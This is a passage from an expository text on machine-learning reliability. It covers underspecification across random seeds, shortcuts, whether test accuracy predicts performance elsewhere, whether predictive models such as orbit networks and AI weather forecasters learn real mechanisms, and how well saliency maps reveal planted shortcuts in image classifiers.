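Li also considers a case where the core clue is always right. Training still gives the shortcut some weight, but never enough to change an answer, so the model makes no mistakes anywhere. Knowing that a model uses a shortcut is therefore not enough to predict failure. We also need to know how reliable the shortcut is where the model will be used.

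### One growth curve, two epidemics

Underspecification is the situation in which one training procedure can yield many models with equal test scores that behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic that has only two adjustable numbers. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. The transmission rate β is the number of people whom each infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person is infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

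dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where the first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Infections then grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Consider two diseases, each of which starts with 10 infected people in a country of 50 million:

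| | Long illness | Short illness |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, β | 0.3 per day | 0.7 per day |
| Infectious period, D | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.2 per day | 0.2 per day |
| Infected after 20 days | 546 | 546 |
| People each case would infect, βD | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

The peaks differ because infections stop growing when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. This happens when the susceptible share falls to 1/(βD), which is a third of the population for the long illness and 71% for the short one. The share infected at that moment is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which comes to about 15 million people for the long illness and 2.3 million for the short one.

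A forecaster who fitted the model to the first 20 days, keeping a few randomly chosen days for testing, could arrive at either pair of numbers and get an almost perfect score. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the result depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure. The equations were exactly right, because the team had used them to generate the data.

Epidemiologists solve this problem with outside information. Studies of patients show how long people stay infectious (D), and surveys of social contacts help determine β. This information is useful because both numbers have a meaning, so a doctor who knows that patients recover in two days can reject a model that sets D to 10. Opacity does not cause underspecification, since this transparent model is underspecified too, but it makes the remedy harder to apply because nobody knows what most of a network's 22 million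 weights should be.

### Equal scores, different failures

Large networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. To find out whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times and changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. These networks could give different answers, unlike the two that drew the same skull. The team confirmed that the networks' ordinary test scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check whether a model behaves in a particular required way.

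A *shifted* evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The team trained 50 networks of a common type, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Their accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, plus or minus 0.11 points. The team then tested them on corrupted copies of the pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on a collection of about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets:

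| Test pictures | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 larger pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' scores differed about 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the standard ones. A network's standard score did not reliably predict its score on corrupted pictures. The networks also disagreed on individual pictures more than you would expect from their equal scores. On average, two networks gave different answers for 16% of the standard pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

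The team also trained 10 copies of a network that grades retinal photographs, much like the one by Gulshan and colleagues. They tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the standard test, and the smaller sample could not easily explain all of the difference. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A clinic using the new type of camera could not have told from the standard test which copy to install.

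A *stratified* evaluation compares a model's performance across groups within the test data. Researchers used this method to test 10 copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, comparing their accuracy across skin types. Accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but chance could explain most of this variation. The clearest exception was one of the darker types, with 798 cases, where accuracy varied more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03).

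A *contrastive* evaluation changes one thing in an input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and trained them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each version was right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time on the ordinary test. The researchers then gave them sentences in which the pronoun referred either to a person with a named profession or to someone else, and switched the pronoun's gender. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some versions therefore relied on a stereotype much more than others, despite having nearly the same test score.

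Simple models can have the same problem. Genetic risk scores, for example, add up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually keep only one from each such cluster. Which one they keep hardly matters as long as the population stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The scores did about equally well on British people, but a score's performance on them was only weakly related to its performance on people of other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

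Choosing a different random seed may only replace one weakness with another. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simplified network mathematically and found that, for any one model, they could shift the inputs slightly in a direction that tripled its error but hardly affected a model trained with a different seed.

Stress tests are most convincing when the testers can be sure that the right answer has not changed. Tanaka and colleagues found such a case in programs that search for the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. Some of these programs use only which of two points is lower, so stretching the heights unevenly without changing their order does not affect what they do. The team trained a model to predict which of two such programs would do better on a given landscape, and then stretched the test landscapes. The model's R², the share of the variation in the results that it accounted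 for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. Since the correct answers had not changed, the model must have relied on information that the programs do not use.

A model that used only features unaffected by stretching had an R² of 0.45 on both the original and the stretched landscapes. An ordinary test would have ranked it far below the other model. Adding stretched landscapes to the training data also improved results on them, but it lowered R² on the original ones by up to 0.31.

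### Larger pretrained models

Developers now usually adapt a large model already trained on a huge, varied dataset. Such pretraining has "dramatically improved" results on unfamiliar kinds of data, according to *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*. The 2020 experiments already showed part of this improvement, with the larger networks correctly identifying about 52% of the ObjectNet pictures and the smaller ones about 26%.

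The seed also seems to matter less in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models of several sizes from different seeds and compared their probabilities for each next word or piece of a word. The models first became more alike and then moved apart. Late in training the larger ones grew more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Their predictions were more alike for common words than for rare ones, as we would expect if the data determine a model's behaviour only where there are many examples.

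Adapting a pretrained model can bring the problem back. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition system built around a language model with 2 billion weights. Each of their six runs used 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks and began from the same weights, so the random seed mainly affected the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training. The six systems' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks. They differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many different speakers, where the system that did best on the audiobooks did worst.

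When Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of recordings in an accent test from 2,333 to 8,998, the margin of error for a single system became nine times narrower, but the differences between seeds stayed almost the same. The usual margin of error does not show how much a result might change if the developers trained the model again with a different seed.

Three runs of a version four times as large differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Increasing the training data to 960 hours and including harder recordings also reduced the effect of the seed, but did not remove it. Variety may have mattered more than quantity, since going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech had increased the differences on the main fairness measure. But the team's attempt to separate the two was inconclusive, and six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

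Large models can use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes experiments on two models that take both pictures and text, with 7 billion and 11 billion weights. The models received further training on pictures in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. They got better at such pictures, even with types of shortcut that were not in the training examples, but they got worse at ordinary pictures. This suggests that shortcuts had been contributing to their good results on ordinary pictures. These models are far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026, so the experiments do not show how much of the problem remains at that scale.

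### How often test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Held-out scores are often a good guide to which model works better on new kinds of data, so shortcuts and underspecification are not serious everywhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared thousands of models on pairs of tests, one from the training distribution and one from another. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the results usually fell close to a rising line. Among 219 ImageNet models, accuracy on the original test accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on new photographs collected by Recht and colleagues. The figure was 98.4% for satellite pictures from later years, scored on the region where each model did worst.

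This is consistent with the results from the 50 ResNet-50 networks. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and across that range a better test score usually means better performance elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with almost the same score, and the small differences did not help in choosing between them. A developer choosing among a few top models has the same problem.

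Miller and colleagues also found some exceptions, including models that checked microscope images of lymph node tissue for breast cancer that had spread. The second test used images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained large when the team averaged ten training runs of each model. Training on altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

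Even where the line rises, it can hide a group of cases for which the better model does worse. Suppose two models classify 1,000 X-rays from a new hospital, and one of them had the higher score on the original test:

| | Lower original score | Higher original score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 750 X-rays | 450 (60%) | 420 (56%) |
| Correct among the other 250 | 100 (40%) | 220 (88%) |
| Correct overall | 550 (55%) | 640 (64%) |

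The model with the higher original score also performs better overall at the new hospital, but it performs worse for three quarters of the patients.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in real data. They trained 1,800 models to detect signs of disease in chest X-rays from four collections, then tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, the correlation between a model's original score and its new score was 0.86. They then used a program to search for X-rays on which the relationship reversed, and it found a group of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60.

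Because a search like this could find patterns that exist only by chance, the team chose the X-rays with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. Random groups of the same size still showed a strong positive correlation. The X-rays that were hardest for the models showed a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs appeared in 68% of the X-rays in the reversed group, compared with 61% in the whole collection. That difference is too small for a doctor to use it to decide which patients belong to the group. In some other datasets, only a small group of pictures showed a reversal.

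Noisy data can also make models with better test scores do worse elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple type of model that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

Miller and colleagues' rising lines could mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, or that the benchmarks do not expose them. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift will expose a model's reliance on a shortcut, and shows that the rising line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks it examined still show the line, which suggests that they change the data in many ways but leave the shortcuts working. Olawale Salaudeen, who worked on both this study and the X-ray study, says in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical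 AI Applications* that researchers in the field tend to assume that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

The benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, because nobody chose them to represent the places where people use models. A benchmark that leaves shortcuts intact is realistic if they usually keep working when a model moves to a new place, but too easy if they often break. A hospital can avoid this general question by testing the model on its own patients. For the cancer images, such a test would have separated the models that were 95% accurate at that hospital from those that were guessing.

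## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned how the world works?

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients learns how often the model is right there, but not necessarily whether the model has learned anything about what causes the disease. Similarly, in the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and he could predict positions very precisely without knowing why planets move that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, which also describes things that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

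### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits learns Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of every body at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999) in solar systems outside its training data.

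In Newton's mechanics, everything a planet does next follows from its state: the masses involved and the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun. To find out whether the network relied on this state, the team used what they call an inductive bias probe. A system's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to settle on when the data leave it a choice. The probe has four steps:

1. Invent 100 small tasks. In each, the correct answer is a different weighted sum of the quantities in the state.
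2. Take 100 examples of each task and retrain a separate copy of the orbit network on them. So few examples leave many possible rules open.
3. Run all 100 copies on the same new orbits.
4. Compare the answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the oracle gives similar answers for two orbits, a network that relies on the state should do so too.

The network did badly. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

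The team also retrained the network to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. When they gave this program the predictions of an oracle, it found Newton's law. When they gave it the network's predictions for five sets of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance at all.

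The network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, and they departed from it in different ways in different samples. These formulas are not evidence of laws that the network had learned, because a search program returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

A small planet's path does not reveal its mass, because a planet twice as heavy feels twice the force and moves in the same way. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues gave the network the correct force at two points in each test orbit. Anyone who knows the law of gravity could calculate the other forces in the orbit from just one of these values, since the force at twice the distance is a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

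A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests that networks learn which moves are legal rather than where every piece is. The team trained networks on lists of moves until their top choice for the next move was legal at least about 90% of the time. They then retrained some of the networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The original training only required the networks to predict legal moves, so it did not penalise them for confusing two boards that allow the same moves.

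### Two positions or a hundred

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as separate symbols. At the start of training, the network therefore had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It had to learn the layout of space from examples, and did so only roughly. The best match to the true coordinates that Liu and colleagues found in the trained network had an R² of about 0.86.

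They made three changes in a simpler setting, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass:

- They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar values from the start.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up as the network predicted one step after another, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.
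- They limited how many past positions the network could see.

The last change determined which kind of physics appeared. By Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step Δt is short:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × GM × current / r³

Here M is the sun's mass, and the positions are measured from the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun.

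Liu and colleagues then checked which quantities they could recover from the network's internal values by taking a weighted sum of them, a method called linear probing:

| Past positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network was given two past positions, it represented the force almost perfectly. When it was given a hundred, it represented the ellipse instead, as if it were fitting a curve to the past positions and extending it. So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found depended on choices about the input that the developers could change, rather than on a general inability of transformers to represent forces.

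But the network that fit ellipses better also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out noise. A developer choosing by test score would have picked this Keplerian network over the Newtonian one.

The advantage might not last if something disturbed the orbit. If an asteroid knocked a planet onto a new path, then two positions later a network that uses only the last two positions would use only points from the new orbit, while a network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred would still include points from the old one. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning the mechanism allows reliable prediction in unfamiliar situations, but their experiments did not test this.

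Their evidence also does not show that the network learned Newton's full law of gravitation. The sun's mass never varied, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A probe shows only that a quantity can be recovered from a network's internal values, not that the network uses it to make predictions.

### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting provides a similar comparison outside the laboratory. Physics-based models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. AI weather models contain no such equations and learn from decades of past weather, yet they now often get better average scores. If they have only learned past patterns, they should have trouble with record-breaking weather.

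Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* by comparing three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The three AI models had learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Their training data ran from 1979 to 2017, or to 2019 for the version of GraphCast that forecast 2020.

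They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not all separate events.

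Across all weather in 2020, every AI model predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and every one except Pangu-Weather predicted temperature better at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar.

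Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, which puts a soft cap on their forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data. Forecasts based on physical equations don't have this cap. The team expected newer AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have the same problem because they learn from the same data.

### Cautious forecasts

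Two replies in October 2026 disputed this explanation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the AI models in the study had been trained to minimise squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the average of all the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes among them. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so averaging does not weaken its extremes.

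An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the temperature somewhere varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Forecast A varies just as much and has a correlation of 0.8 with the actual temperature. Forecast B is forecast A with every departure from normal multiplied by 0.8, which is the multiplier that makes the average squared error smallest. If everything follows a bell curve, the results are:

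| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error, all days | 3.2° | 3.0° |
| Average shortfall on days 15° above normal | 3.0° | 5.4° |
| Average shortfall on days 20° above normal | 4.0° | 7.2° |

B is better overall but worse on extreme days, and its shortfall grows in proportion to how extreme the day is. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. But B is no worse than A at extrapolating, because dividing B by 0.8 gives A.

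*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared the models after applying the same statistical adjustment to each one's forecasts, so that differences in strength did not affect the comparison. GraphCast then beat HRES on record-breaking events for every variable and lead time in the study. However, the adjustment used the same data as the test, so a forecaster could not count on the full improvement when predicting new events.

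The choice of reference data also matters. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For two-day-ahead forecasts of temperature records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the European Centre's own estimate of the weather. For wind records, HRES predicted wind strength more accurately with either reference.

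Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They also tested a version of GraphCast against HRES using the European Centre's estimate for both, and HRES still did better on the records. In another test they raised and lowered each model's forecasts to see how well it could trade missed records against false alarms, and HRES again did better. So the objections do not explain the whole result, and the wind results in particular still suggest a real weakness.

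### Newer weather models

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of averages by testing newer AI models that produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts for the same moment. If 20 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast chance of a new record is 40%. The researchers compared forecasts over land in 2022 from two such models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from the European Centre's physics-based ensemble.

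For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none). Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but its Brier scores were still worse than the AI models'.

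The results were less consistent when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, partly because only about half of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in the European Centre's estimate. They therefore checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better than the physics-based ensemble, but 50–52% of station records were still hotter than any of their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the ensemble.

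Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and looked further beyond the old records. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' advantage on a score that counts both missed records and false alarms rose from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. (The standard deviation here measures how much a cell's monthly maximum varies from year to year.)

Most of this larger advantage came from avoiding false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in the ERA5 record. There were only 28 cases of such heat, some probably from the same heatwave, and WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on those cases. For wind, one AI model beat the physics-based ensemble at every lead time and depth in the study. Two others lost their advantage on deeper records at longer lead times,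 and a small version of GenCast did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

The newer models therefore now outperform the leading physics-based ensemble on record heat in general, but their performance on the most extreme heat is uncertain and their results on wind are mixed. The evidence from tropical cyclones is also encouraging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones and found that the two operational models had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than they did globally.

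Zhang and colleagues had suggested adding simulated extremes to the training data. They cite an earlier finding that the AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. The newer models got better at forecasting record heat without simulated extremes, since they learned from reconstructions of past weather.

These results count against the argument that a model without physical equations must fail beyond the record, but they don't show that the models have learned those equations. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, weather that is new in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data. London broke its temperature record in July 2022, for example, but temperatures like that are familiar in southern Spain. A model could predict local records well by applying patterns from hotter places, and have more trouble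 with an atmospheric state that has not occurred anywhere.

### Two perfect predictors

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that better forecasts cannot establish what a model has learned. They consider scientists who train a network on some phenomenon, use another method to explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. Scientists usually support this inference with two checks. The reliability check compares the network's predictions with what happens in the world, and the faithfulness check compares the explanation with the network. Neither check compares how the network works with how the phenomenon works.

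The gap remains even when both checks are passed perfectly. To show this, Oh and Jin imagine two networks that predict a phenomenon perfectly for every possible input. The first works in the same way as the phenomenon and the second works differently. Each comes with a perfectly faithful explanation, so both pass both checks, but only the first network's explanation is true of the phenomenon. A scientist who has one of these networks cannot tell from the checks which one it is.

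The network that adds numbers modulo 113 by rotating through angles could have learned from examples produced in different ways. If they came from a wheel with 113 teeth, which someone turns by *a* teeth and then by *b* teeth before reading its position, the explanation of the network would also be a fair description of the wheel. The examples could instead have come from a clerk who adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. The wheel and the clerk give the same answer to all 12,769 questions, so the training data, the network and the explanation would all be the same, but the explanation would be wrong about how the clerk adds.

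Oh and Jin also describe a more practical case, in which a network detects disease from how patients lie for an X-ray. If sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test, external validation will not reveal that the network relies on position. Adding another hospital helps only if the link between position and disease does not hold there. Researchers could instead X-ray a sick patient in the position that healthy patients usually take, or find a ward where everyone lies the same way. But to think of these tests, they have to suspect that position matters, which comes from knowing how people take X-rays.

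Oh and Jin argue that if developers build the right structure into a network from the start, that structure is the developers' assumption rather than something they discovered from the network. The orbit experiments support this argument. Liu and colleagues limited their network to two past positions because they knew that Newton's laws need only two, and they looked for the force inside it because they knew there was one to find.

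The argument proves that perfect prediction and a faithful explanation do not guarantee a true account of the phenomenon. It is less convincing as a claim that prediction and explanation provide no evidence of a true account. A physicist's equation could also match every observation and misdescribe the mechanism, but physicists still accept well-tested equations, partly because one simple law accounts for many kinds of observation. A network's success is weaker evidence the more likely it is that a network with a different structure would have done as well. The orbit and Othello experiments suggest that this is quite likely, so accuracy on a single task is weak evidence.

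### Evidence from outside the model

The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more optimistic about learning from opaque models. Oh and Jin report that she thinks a network can help scientists understand a phenomenon without resembling it, as long as there is a suitable link between facts about the network and claims about the world. She compares networks to idealised models, which scientists already find useful even though parts of them are false. She thinks networks can provide "how-possibly" explanations, which describe what might cause a phenomenon without establishing that it does.

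Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar argument by Helen Meskhidze about cosmology, where researchers use networks alongside simulations of how matter clusters in the universe. The simulations already contain the physics that cosmologists consider important for this clustering. Meskhidze argues that the networks can add to scientific understanding because what researchers learn from them is grounded in a model they already understand.

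Sullivan's view is compatible with most of what Oh and Jin claim. Oh and Jin accept that an opaque model can suggest a possible explanation, but say that even this requires outside evidence. Without it, researchers can't tell a promising feature from an accident of the training data. The researchers who studied aftershocks had such evidence because they could compare a network's forecasts with physical quantities that geophysicists already knew how to calculate.

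Outside evidence can have weaknesses too. Doboszewski and Elder discuss images of black holes, which astronomers reconstruct from sparse radio signals that fit many different pictures. They think astronomers can trust opaque networks in this work where other methods independently check the results. Some proposed uses of networks depend on physical simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about these simulations. The simulations rest on known physics, but astronomers do not fully understand why they succeed or fail, and a network that depends on them could inherit their errors.

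### Valleys in the data

In one case from brain research, scientists could compare a model's account with the truth. *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models* (2020) used a type of model that is flexible but easy to interpret. The model describes the activity of neurons as a ball rolling over a landscape while random jolts push it about. Activity tends to stay in the valleys, so it fluctuates around a single level if the landscape has one valley and switches between two levels if it has two.

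The researchers first generated artificial recordings from landscapes they had chosen, then trained the model to infer the landscapes from them. Early in training, the model usually found roughly the right shape. As training continued, it added false valleys and bumps because of noise in the recordings. These hardly affected its score on held-out data, so a long series of models with different landscapes predicted almost equally well.

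Choosing the model with the best held-out score did not solve the problem, because the chosen model had the right landscape for some recordings and false features for others. Held-out data also contain noise, so which model scored best depended partly on luck. *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data* (2023) found something similar with a type of neural network. A better held-out score did not necessarily mean that the network's internal representation was closer to the truth.

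The 2020 study addresses this by training on two separate samples of the data and comparing the resulting landscapes. Real valleys should appear in both, while those caused by noise should differ. The landscapes compared must be equally complex, because training finds the same features at different times in different samples. The researchers increased the complexity step by step and stopped where the two landscapes began to diverge. This method reliably recovered the right shape from artificial data. In recordings from monkey visual cortex, it found two valleys, which suggests that the neurons switch between a more active and a less active state.

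The same kind of comparison would have raised doubts about the orbit network, whose predictions implied a different law of gravity in each of five samples. But agreement between samples only rules out features caused by random noise. If doctors mark most cancers in ink, the ink will appear in both halves of the data, so the comparison won't rule it out. The same is true of the way patients lie for an X-ray. The method also needs a measure of complexity. The researchers had one for their landscapes, but there is still none for neural networks in general.

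### Using a prediction and explaining a disease

An astronomer who only needs to know where to point a telescope should use the network that fits ellipses, because it is more accurate. How a model works can give a reason to doubt its accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but that doubt still has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues had a plausible reason to expect AI ensembles to forecast record heat poorly, but forecasts of actual records showed that the AI ensembles were mostly more accurate than the physics-based ensemble.

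A good score also supports only the kind of prediction that the test measured. The orbit network's R² of 0.9999 was for positions, so it gave no reason to trust the network's predictions of forces.

To explain a phenomenon, researchers have to study it as well as the model. Suppose an eye researcher finds that Google's retina network relies on a faint pattern around the blood vessels that no doctor has described. She could check whether the pattern appears in photographs from other cameras, whether it appears before the known lesions in patients she follows for several years, and whether it fades when treatment works. If all three are true, she has evidence of a new sign of the disease, and that evidence would be just as good if she had noticed the pattern herself.

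## Does looking inside a model add evidence that testing cannot?

If a screening clinic's network has passed its tests, the main reason to look inside it would be to find failures that the test data do not show. In the pneumonia project, researchers found one such failure by reading the model's rule about asthma.

To provide such a warning, a method has to give different results for models that will fail and models that will not. It also has to work for people who do not yet suspect a problem. A developer who already wonders whether a network relies on ink marks can erase the ink from some photographs and run the network again, which is an ordinary stress test and does not require looking inside the network.

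### How a heat map is made

The usual post-hoc explanation of an image model is a heat map, also called a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the predicted probability of disease from 0.900 to 0.903, the gradient for that pixel is 0.3. Backpropagation calculates the gradient for every pixel at once, and a program then colours the pixels with the largest values.

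There are many variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients fades the image in from a blank one and averages the gradients along the way. Grad-CAM uses the values in a late layer instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map.

A feature-attribution score shows how much an input of any kind contributed to a model's output. In the Scottish screening formula, L₄ has a weight of 6, so an L₄ of 0.5 contributes 3 points to a patient's total. In a network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so a method called LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a doctor sees a warning of kidney failure attributed 25% to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine.

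### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which features an ordinary network uses, so researchers check these methods on networks with a planted shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to tell cars from cats after someone added a small white square to the corner of every car picture. Its accuracy was 98% on test pictures with the square and 63% on pictures without it. On pictures with the square, the gradient map peaked on the square 96% of the time, and the Grad-CAM map always did. The textbook concludes that these methods can reveal a shortcut, "but only if you know to check".

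Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations help users detect a spurious correlation they do not already know about. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee arthritis and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10%.

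On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's heat maps highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to an ideal map marking only the tag, they scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But the normal network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". The team warned some participants about possible shortcuts and did not warn the others. The median ratings were:

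| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

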